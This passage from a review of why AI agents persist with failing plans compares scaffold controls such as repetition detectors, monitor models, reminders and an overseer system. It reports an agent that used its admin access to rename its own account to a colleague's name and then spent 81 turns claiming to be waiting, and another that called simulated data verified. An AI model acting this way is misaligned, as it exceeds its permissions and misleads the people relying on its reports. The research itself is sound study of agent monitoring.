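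### Saving good versions and consulting other models

One remedy Kim and colleagues propose is for the scaffold to save a checkpoint of the code whenever an edit passes the tests, so that later edits can't destroy that version. To test the idea, they submitted the five exact fixes from the middle of the failed runs to the benchmark, and all five passed.

This confirms that the agents had working fixes, but it is weak evidence that the checkpoint would help. The five patches were identical to the reference patch, so they were almost certain to pass, and no agent ran with checkpoints. The possible gain also looks small. SWE-agent made 3,500 attempts at these tasks across the seven models, so rescuing all five runs would have raised its success rate by 0.14 percentage points, and rescuing all 30 exact and near matches by 0.86 points.

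A working checkpoint would also need a way to identify a good patch. SWE-bench evaluates a patch partly with tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, but the agent doesn't have access to these tests. The project's existing tests often pass while the fault is still present, so passing them doesn't show that an edit has fixed it. The agent would need to write its own test, and if that test was faulty, the scaffold might preserve a wrong patch. Testing also takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues estimate that running tests after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

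The other remedy uses agreement between models to confirm to an agent that it is looking in the right place. GPT-5 attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Whenever it opened a file that at least three of the six other models had also opened for the same task, the scaffold added a message confirming that the file was relevant. GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the tasks with these messages and 66.0% without them.

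If the messages had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). Kim and colleagues therefore call the result directional, and calculate that an experiment of this size has only about a 50% chance of detecting a real gain of three points. Messages based instead on the reference patch produced a statistically clear gain of 4.6 points, but an agent in practical use has no reference patch.

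The reference patches changed only 52% of the files that the models agreed on, so some messages may have encouraged GPT-5 to edit the wrong file. The method also requires six other models to attempt the task first. It is only loosely connected to coherence collapse, because an agent that spoils a nearly correct patch has already found the right file. The experiment measured how many tasks GPT-5 solved, but not whether it spoiled fewer patches.

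### Is a long run a sign of being stuck?

If stuck agents took more steps than others, a scaffold could use the step count to decide when to intervene. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, the 2025 study of three coding agents mentioned earlier, seems to support this. Its failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than its successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, and it suggests that stopping runs early could save computation.

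But successful and failed runs overlapped a great deal in length. SWE-agent's longest successful run on SWE-bench Verified had 447 steps, counting each thought, action and result separately, while its longest failed run had 377. A limit of 400 steps would have stopped at least one successful run and no failed ones.

Harder tasks could also explain the average difference. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. They first compared each agent's successful and failed runs, and found that the failed runs were longer for every agent, by 14% to 112%.

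They then compared different agents' runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that only some agents solved. The relation reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

Both results can be true. Suppose two agents each attempt an easy task and a hard task ten times:

| Agent | Task | Steps in every run | Successful runs out of 10 |
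|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 30 | 9 |
| Careful | Hard | 60 | 5 |
| Hasty | Easy | 20 | 6 |
| Hasty | Hard | 40 | 1 |

The careful agent's failed runs average 55 steps and its successful runs 41, because most of its failures are on the hard task. The same is true of the hasty agent (34 and 23 steps). But when both agents' runs are combined for each task, the successful runs are longer, averaging 26 steps against 22 on the easy task and 57 against 47 on the hard one, because more of them come from the careful agent.

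In this example, run length depends only on the agent and the task, so once you know both, it doesn't help predict whether a particular run will succeed. Researchers could test whether this holds for real agents by running the same agent on the same task many times and comparing the lengths of its successful and failed runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task, so their reversal doesn't show that an agent improves its chances by taking more steps.

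Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, and so did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing. There were exceptions, including one agent that solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. These habits hardly changed with the size of the required patch, so they may help identify a weak agent but not when a good one gets stuck.

Agents can use a similar number of steps very differently. On a task that required a one-line fix to Django's number formatting, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude read the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. A step limit would not have distinguished between the two runs.

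### Dropped plans and early exits

An agent can also depart from its stated plan without deciding to replace it, for example by skipping a planned check. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, call this a failure of plan adherence, and they judge it separately from whether the plan was any good. If the agent writes a new plan, they compare its later actions with the new one, so replanning openly is not a failure of adherence.

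Jia and colleagues draw their main evidence from TRAIL, a public collection of agent runs in which experts have marked the errors. They assigned each error to one or more categories. Their test set contained 59 runs in which a system of two agents researched questions on the web. Of the 281 errors in these runs, 65 involved plan adherence and only 14 involved a poor plan. Experts had rated 52 of the 65 plan-adherence errors (80%) as high-impact, compared with 46% of all errors.

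In these runs, agents failed to follow their plans much more often than they made poor ones. But the 65 errors can include different behaviours, such as skipping a step, carrying it out wrongly or doing something else instead. The category also doesn't distinguish between leaving a good plan and leaving a bad one. An agent that sensibly drops a useless plan but never writes down the new one would score badly on adherence.

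There is less evidence about agents that give up. Kim and colleagues read ten PolyBench runs in which the agent had studied the right file but never edited it. In four, the agent gave up without attempting a repair. It opened the file several times, wrote only scripts to reproduce the fault, and submitted an empty or unrelated patch. In the other six, the agent decided that the fix belonged in a neighbouring file, which is a wrong diagnosis rather than a lack of persistence.

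Two agents described earlier also stopped or switched early: GPT-5.4 in the tests with relabelled tools, and the research agent that gave up its image search. But stopping or switching was the right response in the locked-folder tests, so it isn't a mistake in itself.

To show that an agent was wrong to switch plans, researchers need to estimate what would have happened if it hadn't. They could restart the run many times from just before the switch, much as Shen and colleagues restarted runs to locate decisive steps. They would tell the agent to keep its plan in half of the restarts and to switch in the other half, then compare the success rates. If the agent succeeded more often with the old plan, the switch was a mistake on average, even if the original run succeeded. Repeating this for many switches would show how often agents abandon a plan too early.

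### Calculating whether to continue or switch

Suppose an agent has enough steps left either to finish its current plan or to start a different approach, but not both. Let q be the probability that the current plan is right, given the evidence so far. Let s be the chance that the agent can finish the plan if it is right, and a the chance that the other approach succeeds. If the plan can't succeed when it is wrong, the agent should continue when

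q × s > a.

Past steps matter only for what they produced. Finished work raises s, and work the agent would have to undo or repeat after switching lowers a.

Suppose q is 80%, s is 90% and a is 50%. Continuing has a 72% chance of success, so the agent should continue. Now a test fails. This isn't proof that the plan is wrong, because a test can also fail when a good repair is unfinished. Suppose a test fails 30% of the time if the plan is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is right falls to

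(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57%.

Continuing now has a 51% chance of success, still slightly better than switching. After a second failed test, the probability that the plan is right falls to 31% and the chance of success from continuing falls to 28%, so the agent should switch. This assumes that the second test provides new evidence, which rerunning the same test unchanged would not.

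The agent may also be able to check the plan before deciding. Suppose a short check can establish for certain whether the plan is right, and its only downside is that it leaves fewer steps for the other approach, lowering that approach's chance of success from 50% to 45%. After the check, the agent continues if the plan is right and switches if it is wrong.

| Evidence so far | Plan is right | Success if it continues | Success if it switches | Success if it checks first |
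|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 80% | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| One failed test | 57% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| Two failed tests | 31% | 28% | 50% | 59% |

Checking is the best choice in every row, but it helps most after one failed test, when continuing and switching are almost equally good. The invoicing agent and the agent in the wrong directory could both have run a check of this kind with little effort.

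Some checks take more effort or are less conclusive. In one run described in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, the agent Prometheus had to make a code-checking program skip the files on the user's ignore list. It diagnosed the fault correctly and planned a suitable change. But it then kept reading about how the program handled its settings until it reached a limit, and it produced no patch.

An agent can only estimate these probabilities, and an error in q can be especially harmful. If the invoicing agent treats its guess about settings.ini as certain, q is 100%, and Bayes' rule keeps it at 100% however many tests fail. Dropping the word "probably" from a plan or summary could therefore make later evidence useless, at least for an agent that reasons consistently from what it has written.

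Saved work changes the calculation as well. Suppose that after one failed test the agent has enough steps for both approaches, can tell when one has failed, and has an independent chance of success with each. If it finishes the current plan first and then tries the other approach, it succeeds in

1 − (1 − 0.51) × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 76%

of cases. If it switches first but saves its work, it can come back to the old plan later, and its chance is the same. If it overwrites the old work when it switches, its chance is only 50%. Saving a copy is useful here even if no test can yet tell whether the work is good, although the agent still has to recognise success at the end.

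An agent with a finished patch faces a similar choice when it considers another edit. The edit may repair a wrong patch or break a right one. If r is the probability that the patch is already right, f the chance that the edit repairs a wrong patch and b the chance that it breaks a right one, editing is worthwhile only if

(1 − r) × f > r × b.

Suppose a patch has an 80% chance of being correct (r), and further editing has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong patch (f) and a 10% chance of breaking a correct one (b). Editing then raises the chance of ending with a correct patch by 4 percentage points through repairs but lowers it by 8 through damage, so the agent should submit the patch as it is.

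The same arithmetic applies to a scaffold that intervenes in every run. In Kim and colleagues' test of agreement between models, GPT-5 solved 330 tasks without the messages and failed 170. With the messages, it solved 39 of the tasks it had failed (23%) but failed 24 of those it had solved (7%). Some of these changes would have happened in any repeat, because an agent's results vary. But if both rates held for other agents, the messages would not raise the score of an agent that already solved about three quarters of its tasks, and they would lower the score of a stronger agent.

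## Which scaffolds make an agent reconsider, and how well do they work?

A scaffold that interrupts every run will disrupt some that are going well, so it has to detect which runs have gone wrong. Simple rules catch agents that repeat themselves but miss agents that pursue a wrong plan in varied ways. A second model that monitors the run usually detects a failure too late or not at all. Interventions often change what an agent does next, but whether the agent then solves more tasks is much less certain. The clearest gain comes from COMPASS, a research system in which a separate overseer decides whether to keep or revise the plan. COMPASS uses more than twice as many tokens as the same system without the overseer.

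### Rules that count repetitions

The documentation of OpenHands, an open-source scaffold used mainly for coding, describes a detector that reads the history since the user's last message and looks for five patterns. Four of them are forms of repetition:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action returns the same observation | 4 times |
| The same action returns an error | 3 times |
| The agent writes one message after another without progress | 3 messages |
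| Two pairs of action and observation alternate | 6 cycles |

Rules like these need little computation, and they would have helped in some of the runs described earlier. The agent at Funnel that sent the same database query 254 times would have reached the first threshold at the fourth call, provided the calls were consecutive.

The invoicing agent would not have triggered any of the four rules. It got the same wrong total four times, but it changed something before each new test. The coding agent that built a website in the wrong directory would not have triggered them either. It wrote one page after another, so presumably no two commands were the same, and none returned an error until step 23. Lower thresholds would not have helped, because this agent wasn't repeating itself.

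A scaffold that detects repetition must also respond to it. OpenRouter, a service that offers developers models from many companies, documents a detector that counts consecutive repeated calls and lets developers set a threshold for each response. It can record the streak, block the call, end the run, or give the next turn to a stronger model before switching back to the cheaper one. Blocking alone is risky because the agent may keep retrying the blocked call. Developers can also turn off blocking for tools that are harmless to call repeatedly, such as one that checks whether a long build has finished.

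The *ToolAnchor* experiment described earlier suggests that giving one turn to a stronger model brings only modest gains. When a stronger model replaced a single decision in a failed run, most of the runs still failed.

Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024, counts steps without progress instead of identical calls. An orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator records in a ledger whether the team is making progress or repeating itself. If the team stalls for too long, the orchestrator writes a new plan. This can catch a series of different failed attempts, which a repetition rule would miss, but only if the model detects the stall.

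Wang and colleagues examined 29 failed runs of Magentic-One and found that an agent or tool had flagged a problem in 41% of them. The new plans that followed typically changed the next step but not the mistaken belief behind the loop, so the agents ended up in a similar loop. The full study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 34 of these runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or replanning. No response fully removed the error, and four removed part of it.

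This result follows largely from how Wang and colleagues chose their cases, so it is weaker evidence against replanning than it sounds. They studied only failed runs, and in each one they traced the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. This method excludes runs that a new plan rescued and errors that agents fully repaired, so the study shows how replanning can fail but not how often it does.

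Some of the new plans may also have had too little time to work because their runs crashed. The collection that the Magentic-One runs came from contains 58 failed runs of that system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### A second model that reads along

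Zhao and colleagues tested a more general detector. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a coding run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. In one version they gave the model only the task's name, and in the other they also gave it the main requirements.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the cases past lock-in when it had just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the requirements. The improvement depended on the kind of error:

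| Decisive error | Caught with the task's name | Caught with the requirements as well |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

Knowing the requirements does little to help a monitor spot obstacles, which tend to show in the agent's behaviour. The monitor does need to know a requirement to notice that the agent has neglected it. Even when given the requirements, the monitor missed about two thirds of the false premises, the most common kind of decisive error.

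The median warning came zero steps before lock-in, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it lacks foresight. But the result is partly due to how they framed the task. They asked the monitor whether a run had already passed lock-in, so the correct answer before lock-in was no. A monitor that looked for untested assumptions might have given earlier warnings, but also more false alarms.

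A warning at lock-in can still be useful. Agents that were repairing the wrong problem often carried on for many more steps, and a warning could have prevented some of those steps. The work may also be recoverable at that point, as it probably was in the wrong-directory run.

How far a developer can trust an alarm also depends on how many runs are failing. On early excerpts from successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms in 2% to 3% of cases. Suppose it catches 29% of the cases past lock-in and wrongly flags 3% of all others:

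| Share of cases past lock-in | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 52% |

If an agent seldom fails, nearly half of the alarms would interrupt a run that was not past lock-in, so an alarm should prompt a quick check of the agent's assumptions rather than an automatic change of plan.

### Limiting the length of a repair

A scaffold could also intervene only when a recovery attempt takes too long. Zhao and colleagues suggest this because successful attempts took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, but they don't specify how many steps to allow.

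Five steps would be a poor choice. Since 5 is the median, a limit there would cut off nearly half of the recoveries that went on to succeed. A more useful question is how likely a repair is to succeed if it has already lasted five steps. Suppose that agents begin equally many successful and unsuccessful repairs, and that 50% of the successful ones and 80% of the unsuccessful ones last longer than five steps. The chance that a repair still in progress will succeed is then

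0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 38%.

If 10% of the successful repairs and 50% of the unsuccessful ones last longer than 12 steps, the chance at that point is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

The 80%, the 10% and the equal number of repairs are invented, but the example shows why the response should depend on the limit. After five steps, it makes sense to have the agent test its diagnosis while keeping its work, but the case for dropping the approach is stronger after twelve.

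A scaffold that limits repairs also has to detect the error before the limit can start, whereas the annotators could see in hindsight where a recovery began. In the wrong-directory run, the agent spent sixteen steps writing its pages and wasn't attempting a repair, so a limit on repairs would never have applied.

### What the agent reads after an intervention

Methods that intervene leave the agent with different amounts of its earlier text:

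| Method | When it intervenes | What the agent reads next | Is the old plan still visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPulse | The agent's actions fit a troublesome pattern | The whole history, with a short message after the latest tool output | Yes |
| COMPASS | An overseer notices a problem or signs that the task is complete | A new brief written by another model | Only if the brief repeats it |
| Reflexion | An attempt has failed | The task and the agent's remarks on the failed attempt | Only if the remarks repeat it |
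| Tree search | A line of steps looks unpromising | The history up to an earlier step | Only if it was made before that step |
| Planned fresh start | A work session ends | Saved files and progress notes | Only if these contain it |

Changing the record of an agent's earlier plans may help it reconsider. In Zang and colleagues' study of starting plans, agents depended less on their first plan when this record was shorter or more neutral. But removing old text can also remove evidence against the plan.

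### Reminders in the tool output

In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested what happens when the old plan stays in place. Their software, ToolPulse, sits between a coding agent and its tools. It checks each proposed call before the tool runs and each result before the model reads it, and it adds a message when it detects one of five patterns, two of which resemble plan persistence.

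The first is "failure inertia", in which a call fails with the same tool and the same error as the last failed call within eight steps, and the agent has changed nothing in the program or its environment in between. A repeated error does not count if the agent attempted a repair between the two failures.

The second, "strategic fixation", is a measure of stagnation. ToolPulse describes each step by the tool and its arguments, the length of the agent's reasoning and of the output, the running time, and whether an error occurred. It then compares the last three stretches of equal length, W₁, W₂ and W₃, each of which covers three, five or eight steps. The pattern applies if the distance d between every two of them is below a threshold θ:

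d(W₁, W₂) < θ, d(W₂, W₃) < θ and d(W₁, W₃) < θ.

This rule only requires steps to be similar, so it can catch loops that an exact match would miss. It might also have flagged the agent that was working in the wrong directory, because writing one web page after another produces similar steps. But those steps would have been just as similar in the right directory, so the flag wouldn't have indicated that the directory was wrong.

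The experiment used the SWE-agent scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model attempted 90 repairs in Python, C++ and Java, once without help and once with each of four kinds of message. Another model, Kimi-K3, then judged whether an alarm was justified and whether the agent made a substantive correction within the next three steps.

| Pattern | Alarms | Justified alarms | Justified alarms followed by a correction |
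|---|---|---|---|
| Failure inertia | 154 | 110 | 100 (91%) |
| Repeated cycle of actions | 48 | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Strategic fixation | 1,841 | 1,134 | 699 (62%) |

Strategic fixation triggered an alarm in 570 of the 1,080 runs with messages, but 38% of the alarms were unjustified. The fixation was more common with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3.6-27B, even though DeepSeek solved slightly more tasks without help, so the agent that does more repetitive work isn't necessarily the weaker one.

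Some agents would have changed course without a message, and the main experiment has no matching figures for agents that received none, so the encouraging correction rates don't show how much the messages helped. In a pilot study on 30 Python tasks, Yang and colleagues looked for the same kinds of pattern in runs without reminders. In those runs, DeepSeek made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it did something else at the next step. Loops of similar steps were more persistent. With DeepSeek, the same pattern returned after 22 of 36 alarms in runs without reminders and after 14 of 28 in runs with them. With Qwen3-Coder-Plus, it returned after 12 of 19 and 6 of 17. The reminders may have helped, but the numbers are small and the agents faced different situations in the two sets of runs.

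The agents did not clearly solve more tasks:

| Message | Tasks solved out of 270 | Justified alarms followed by a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | not measured |
| Reminder of what the agent did | 105 | 68% |
| Reminder with a fixed suggestion | 104 | 59% |
| Same reminder and tool output in a structured format | 99 | 53% |
| Advice from a second model | 103 | 56% |

Compared with no help, the plain reminder led agents to solve 15 tasks they had previously failed and fail 11 they had previously solved. This difference could easily be due to chance, since each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Token use fell in some settings and rose in others, and most of the estimates were compatible with no change.

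An agent can thus stop doing something useless without getting closer to a solution. A reminder that it has run the same search three times may lead it to run a test instead, but it still has to find the cause of the fault. The correction rate measures only whether the agent stops the useless action.

Longer messages did not work better overall. A fixed suggestion seemed to help when the right response was simple, as when an agent tried to edit a file it had not opened. Agents corrected this after 11 of 14 alarms with the suggestion and 9 of 16 without it. Advice from a second model had a weaker result, but this may not be due to the advice itself, because the software may have handled repeated alarms differently in that condition. There were 1,124 strategic-fixation alarms with the advice, against 236 with the plain reminder, and most came in unbroken series of up to 30. None of the 717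 alarms in the other three conditions directly followed another.

Reminders can also interrupt a sensible repair. In one pilot run, an agent found that a testing program was missing. Without a reminder, the agent installed it. When reminded to think about the cause of the error, it first wrote alternative code and returned to the installation only after more failures. The pilot reminder appeared after every failed call. The later version appears only when the same error recurs without any change in between, which gives the agent more room to solve the problem.

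### An overseer with its own context

COMPASS, which Wan and colleagues presented in October 2025, gives the decision to persist or revise to a second agent. The overseer reads the main agent's steps but doesn't carry out the task. A third agent, the context manager, decides what the main agent reads. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The overseer drafts a rough plan, and the context manager turns it into a brief for the main agent.
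2. The main agent works from the brief with its search and browsing tools. The overseer reads each new step at the same time, so the main agent doesn't have to wait.
3. If the overseer notices repeated failures, contradictions, wasted effort or signs that the task is complete, it interrupts.
4. The overseer chooses whether the main agent should continue, change its strategy, verify something or finish.
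5. The context manager writes a new brief from the question, earlier notes, latest steps and the overseer's decision. The brief typically has no more than 200 to 300 tokens and lists recent evidence, corrections, open questions and next actions.
6. The system saves the evidence, corrections and open questions as notes, but not the next actions. The main agent starts again from the new brief.

The main agent's reasoning therefore disappears from its context after an interruption. A mistaken belief can still survive if the context manager includes it in the new brief as evidence. The compaction studies described earlier suggest this is a real risk, although source-checked summaries might reduce it.

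Wan and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on GAIA, on difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions with short answers.

| System | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search and browsing | 16.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| The same, with tools for reviewing its reasoning and managing its context | 29.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
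| Best result among the other multi-agent systems | 31.8% | 65.5% | 28.6% |
| COMPASS | 35.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement over the basic agent didn't require a separate overseer. On BrowseComp, a single agent with the two additional tools scored 13.0 points higher than the basic agent, and COMPASS scored another 5.6 points higher. On the other two benchmarks, COMPASS scored 4.7 and 3.3 points higher than the single agent with the added tools.

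A language model also judged how well each system chose between persisting and revising. The table below shows the results on BrowseComp, including versions with one component removed or replaced.

| Version | Correct answers | Kept a valid plan | Changed a failing plan | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.4% | 85% | 48% | 185,000 |
| Without the overseer | 15.2% | 92% | 12% | 85,000 |
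| Without the context manager | 26.4% | 91% | 18% | 156,000 |
| Smaller Gemini model as context manager | 31.8% | 74% | 52% | 212,000 |

Agents hardly ever changed a failing plan without the overseer. With it, they changed failing plans in about half of cases, but they also abandoned valid plans more often. The smaller context manager led to even more revisions and used the most tokens, yet produced fewer correct answers than the full system.

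These rates give a rough idea of when an overseer is worth having. Let x be the share of decisions at which the current plan is failing. Compared with the version that lacks it, the overseer leads to a better choice in 36% of these cases and a worse one in 7% of the others. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, it improves the agent's choices when

0.36x > 0.07(1 − x), that is, when x > 16%.

An agent that often gets stuck would benefit, while one whose plans are nearly always sound might do worse. The calculation assumes the judge's ratings are correct, and the rates could differ for another agent or task.

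The published example of justified persistence shows how easily an interruption could do harm. The agent had to find a football match from the early 1990s with a Brazilian referee and a particular pattern of yellow cards and substitutions. Its second search turned up the right match, Ireland against Romania in 1990, but the agent dismissed it because it assumed the referee, named Wright, was not Brazilian. It then refined its search to look for Brazilian referees of that period and learned that José Roberto Wright was one. The plan was sound even though two searches had failed.

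The full COMPASS system used about 2.2 times as many tokens as the version without the overseer. An agent could use those tokens for several complete attempts instead, but the published results do not compare COMPASS with a simpler agent given the same number of tokens. Combining the answers from several parallel attempts raised COMPASS's score on BrowseComp to 43.7%, with little further gain beyond four attempts. The experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may need less help changing a failing plan.

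### Starting again

The idea of having an agent retry a failed task goes back at least to Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short explanation of what went wrong and starts again with that explanation in its context. The old trajectory is removed, but the explanation can carry a wrong diagnosis into the new attempt. The method also needs some signal that the attempt has failed, and it requires another full attempt. Wan and colleagues tested a loosely related iterative refinement workflow, which answered 30.5% of the BrowseComp questions, compared with 16.8% for the basic agent and 35.4% for COMPASS.

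Tree search, which Tree of Thoughts applied to language models in 2023, lets a model explore alternatives within one attempt. The model proposes several possible next steps and rates them. When a line of steps looks unpromising, the search returns to an earlier point and tries another. The new branch doesn't contain the text of the failed one, but it keeps every assumption made before the two split. Exploring more branches takes more compute. FLARE, the planning method described earlier, is a more recent form of tree search. It made agents more accurate on knowledge-graph questions and better at recovering from a first error, although they still usually failed to recover.

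Backtracking works well in a graph of facts because returning to an earlier point has no side effects. In a coding task, an agent can often restore files from a checkpoint, but it can't undo a payment or a sent message that way. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored to an earlier state may make the same payment again. They judged that restoring the agent to a point just before its error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

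Developers of long coding runs also use planned fresh starts. Yang and colleagues refer to a 2025 design in which the scaffold prepares the environment, keeps a record of progress and hands the work from one session to the next. The agent starts fresh whenever a session ends, whether or not the plan is failing. The old plan survives only in files and notes, so the agent has to reread them and rediscover anything they omit. A new session removes much of the agent's earlier text, but two results described earlier suggest that this isn't enough. Cuadron and Gupta's agents began every request in a new conversation, yet they seldom repaired their earlier mistakes. In the experiments with outdated tools, old experience lowered success even when it was kept in a memory file, though less than when it was in the conversation.

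### Matching the control to the error

A new plan or session helps little if the agent carries its mistaken belief into it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked, for each of their 95 failed runs, which controls could have had access to the error and acted on it. An instance of Claude read each complete run, listed all such controls, and chose the most direct one.

| Control | Runs in which it could have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
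|---|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 |
| The scaffold fixes the goal, permissions and conditions for success at the start | 67% | 17 |
| The agent checks a belief against the environment before acting on it | 43% | 17 |
| A rule interrupts or ends a run that has stalled | 40% | 14 |
| The scaffold stores no claim without a source | 38% | 20 |
| Tests check the result | 21% | 8 |

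The independent judge ranks first because evidence of the error was often available. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. For example, in a system searching for gyms within a certain distance, the verifying agent noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

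Different errors called for different controls. When an agent invented a fact, the most direct remedy was usually a rule against unsourced claims. That rule would not help when a managing agent garbled the task it passed on, as happened in ten runs, because the agents could have found good sources for an answer to the wrong question. Only a comparison with the user's original request would have exposed that mistake. A stall rule can end a loop, but the agent still has to find out why the loop began.

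These figures are judgements about what might have worked. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the controls, and no human annotator checked the records. The 74% for an independent judge is probably too high, because it assumes that a judge with access to the evidence would also recognise what it means. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested had access to everything the agent had done up to that point, and it caught at most 28.8% of the cases past lock-in. The two studies used different tasks and asked different questions of the judge and the monitor, but the gap is a reason to test a judge before relying on one. Asking the agent to check its own work takes fewer resources, but self-checks hardly helped the thinking models in the running-sum task.

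Wang and colleagues describe another run that shows why a single control may not be enough. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a software project. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A stall rule could have ended the wait after a few turns, but to make progress the agent would also have had to check who had received its message. Neither step would have restored the account's name, and only a limit on the agent's permissions could have prevented the change.
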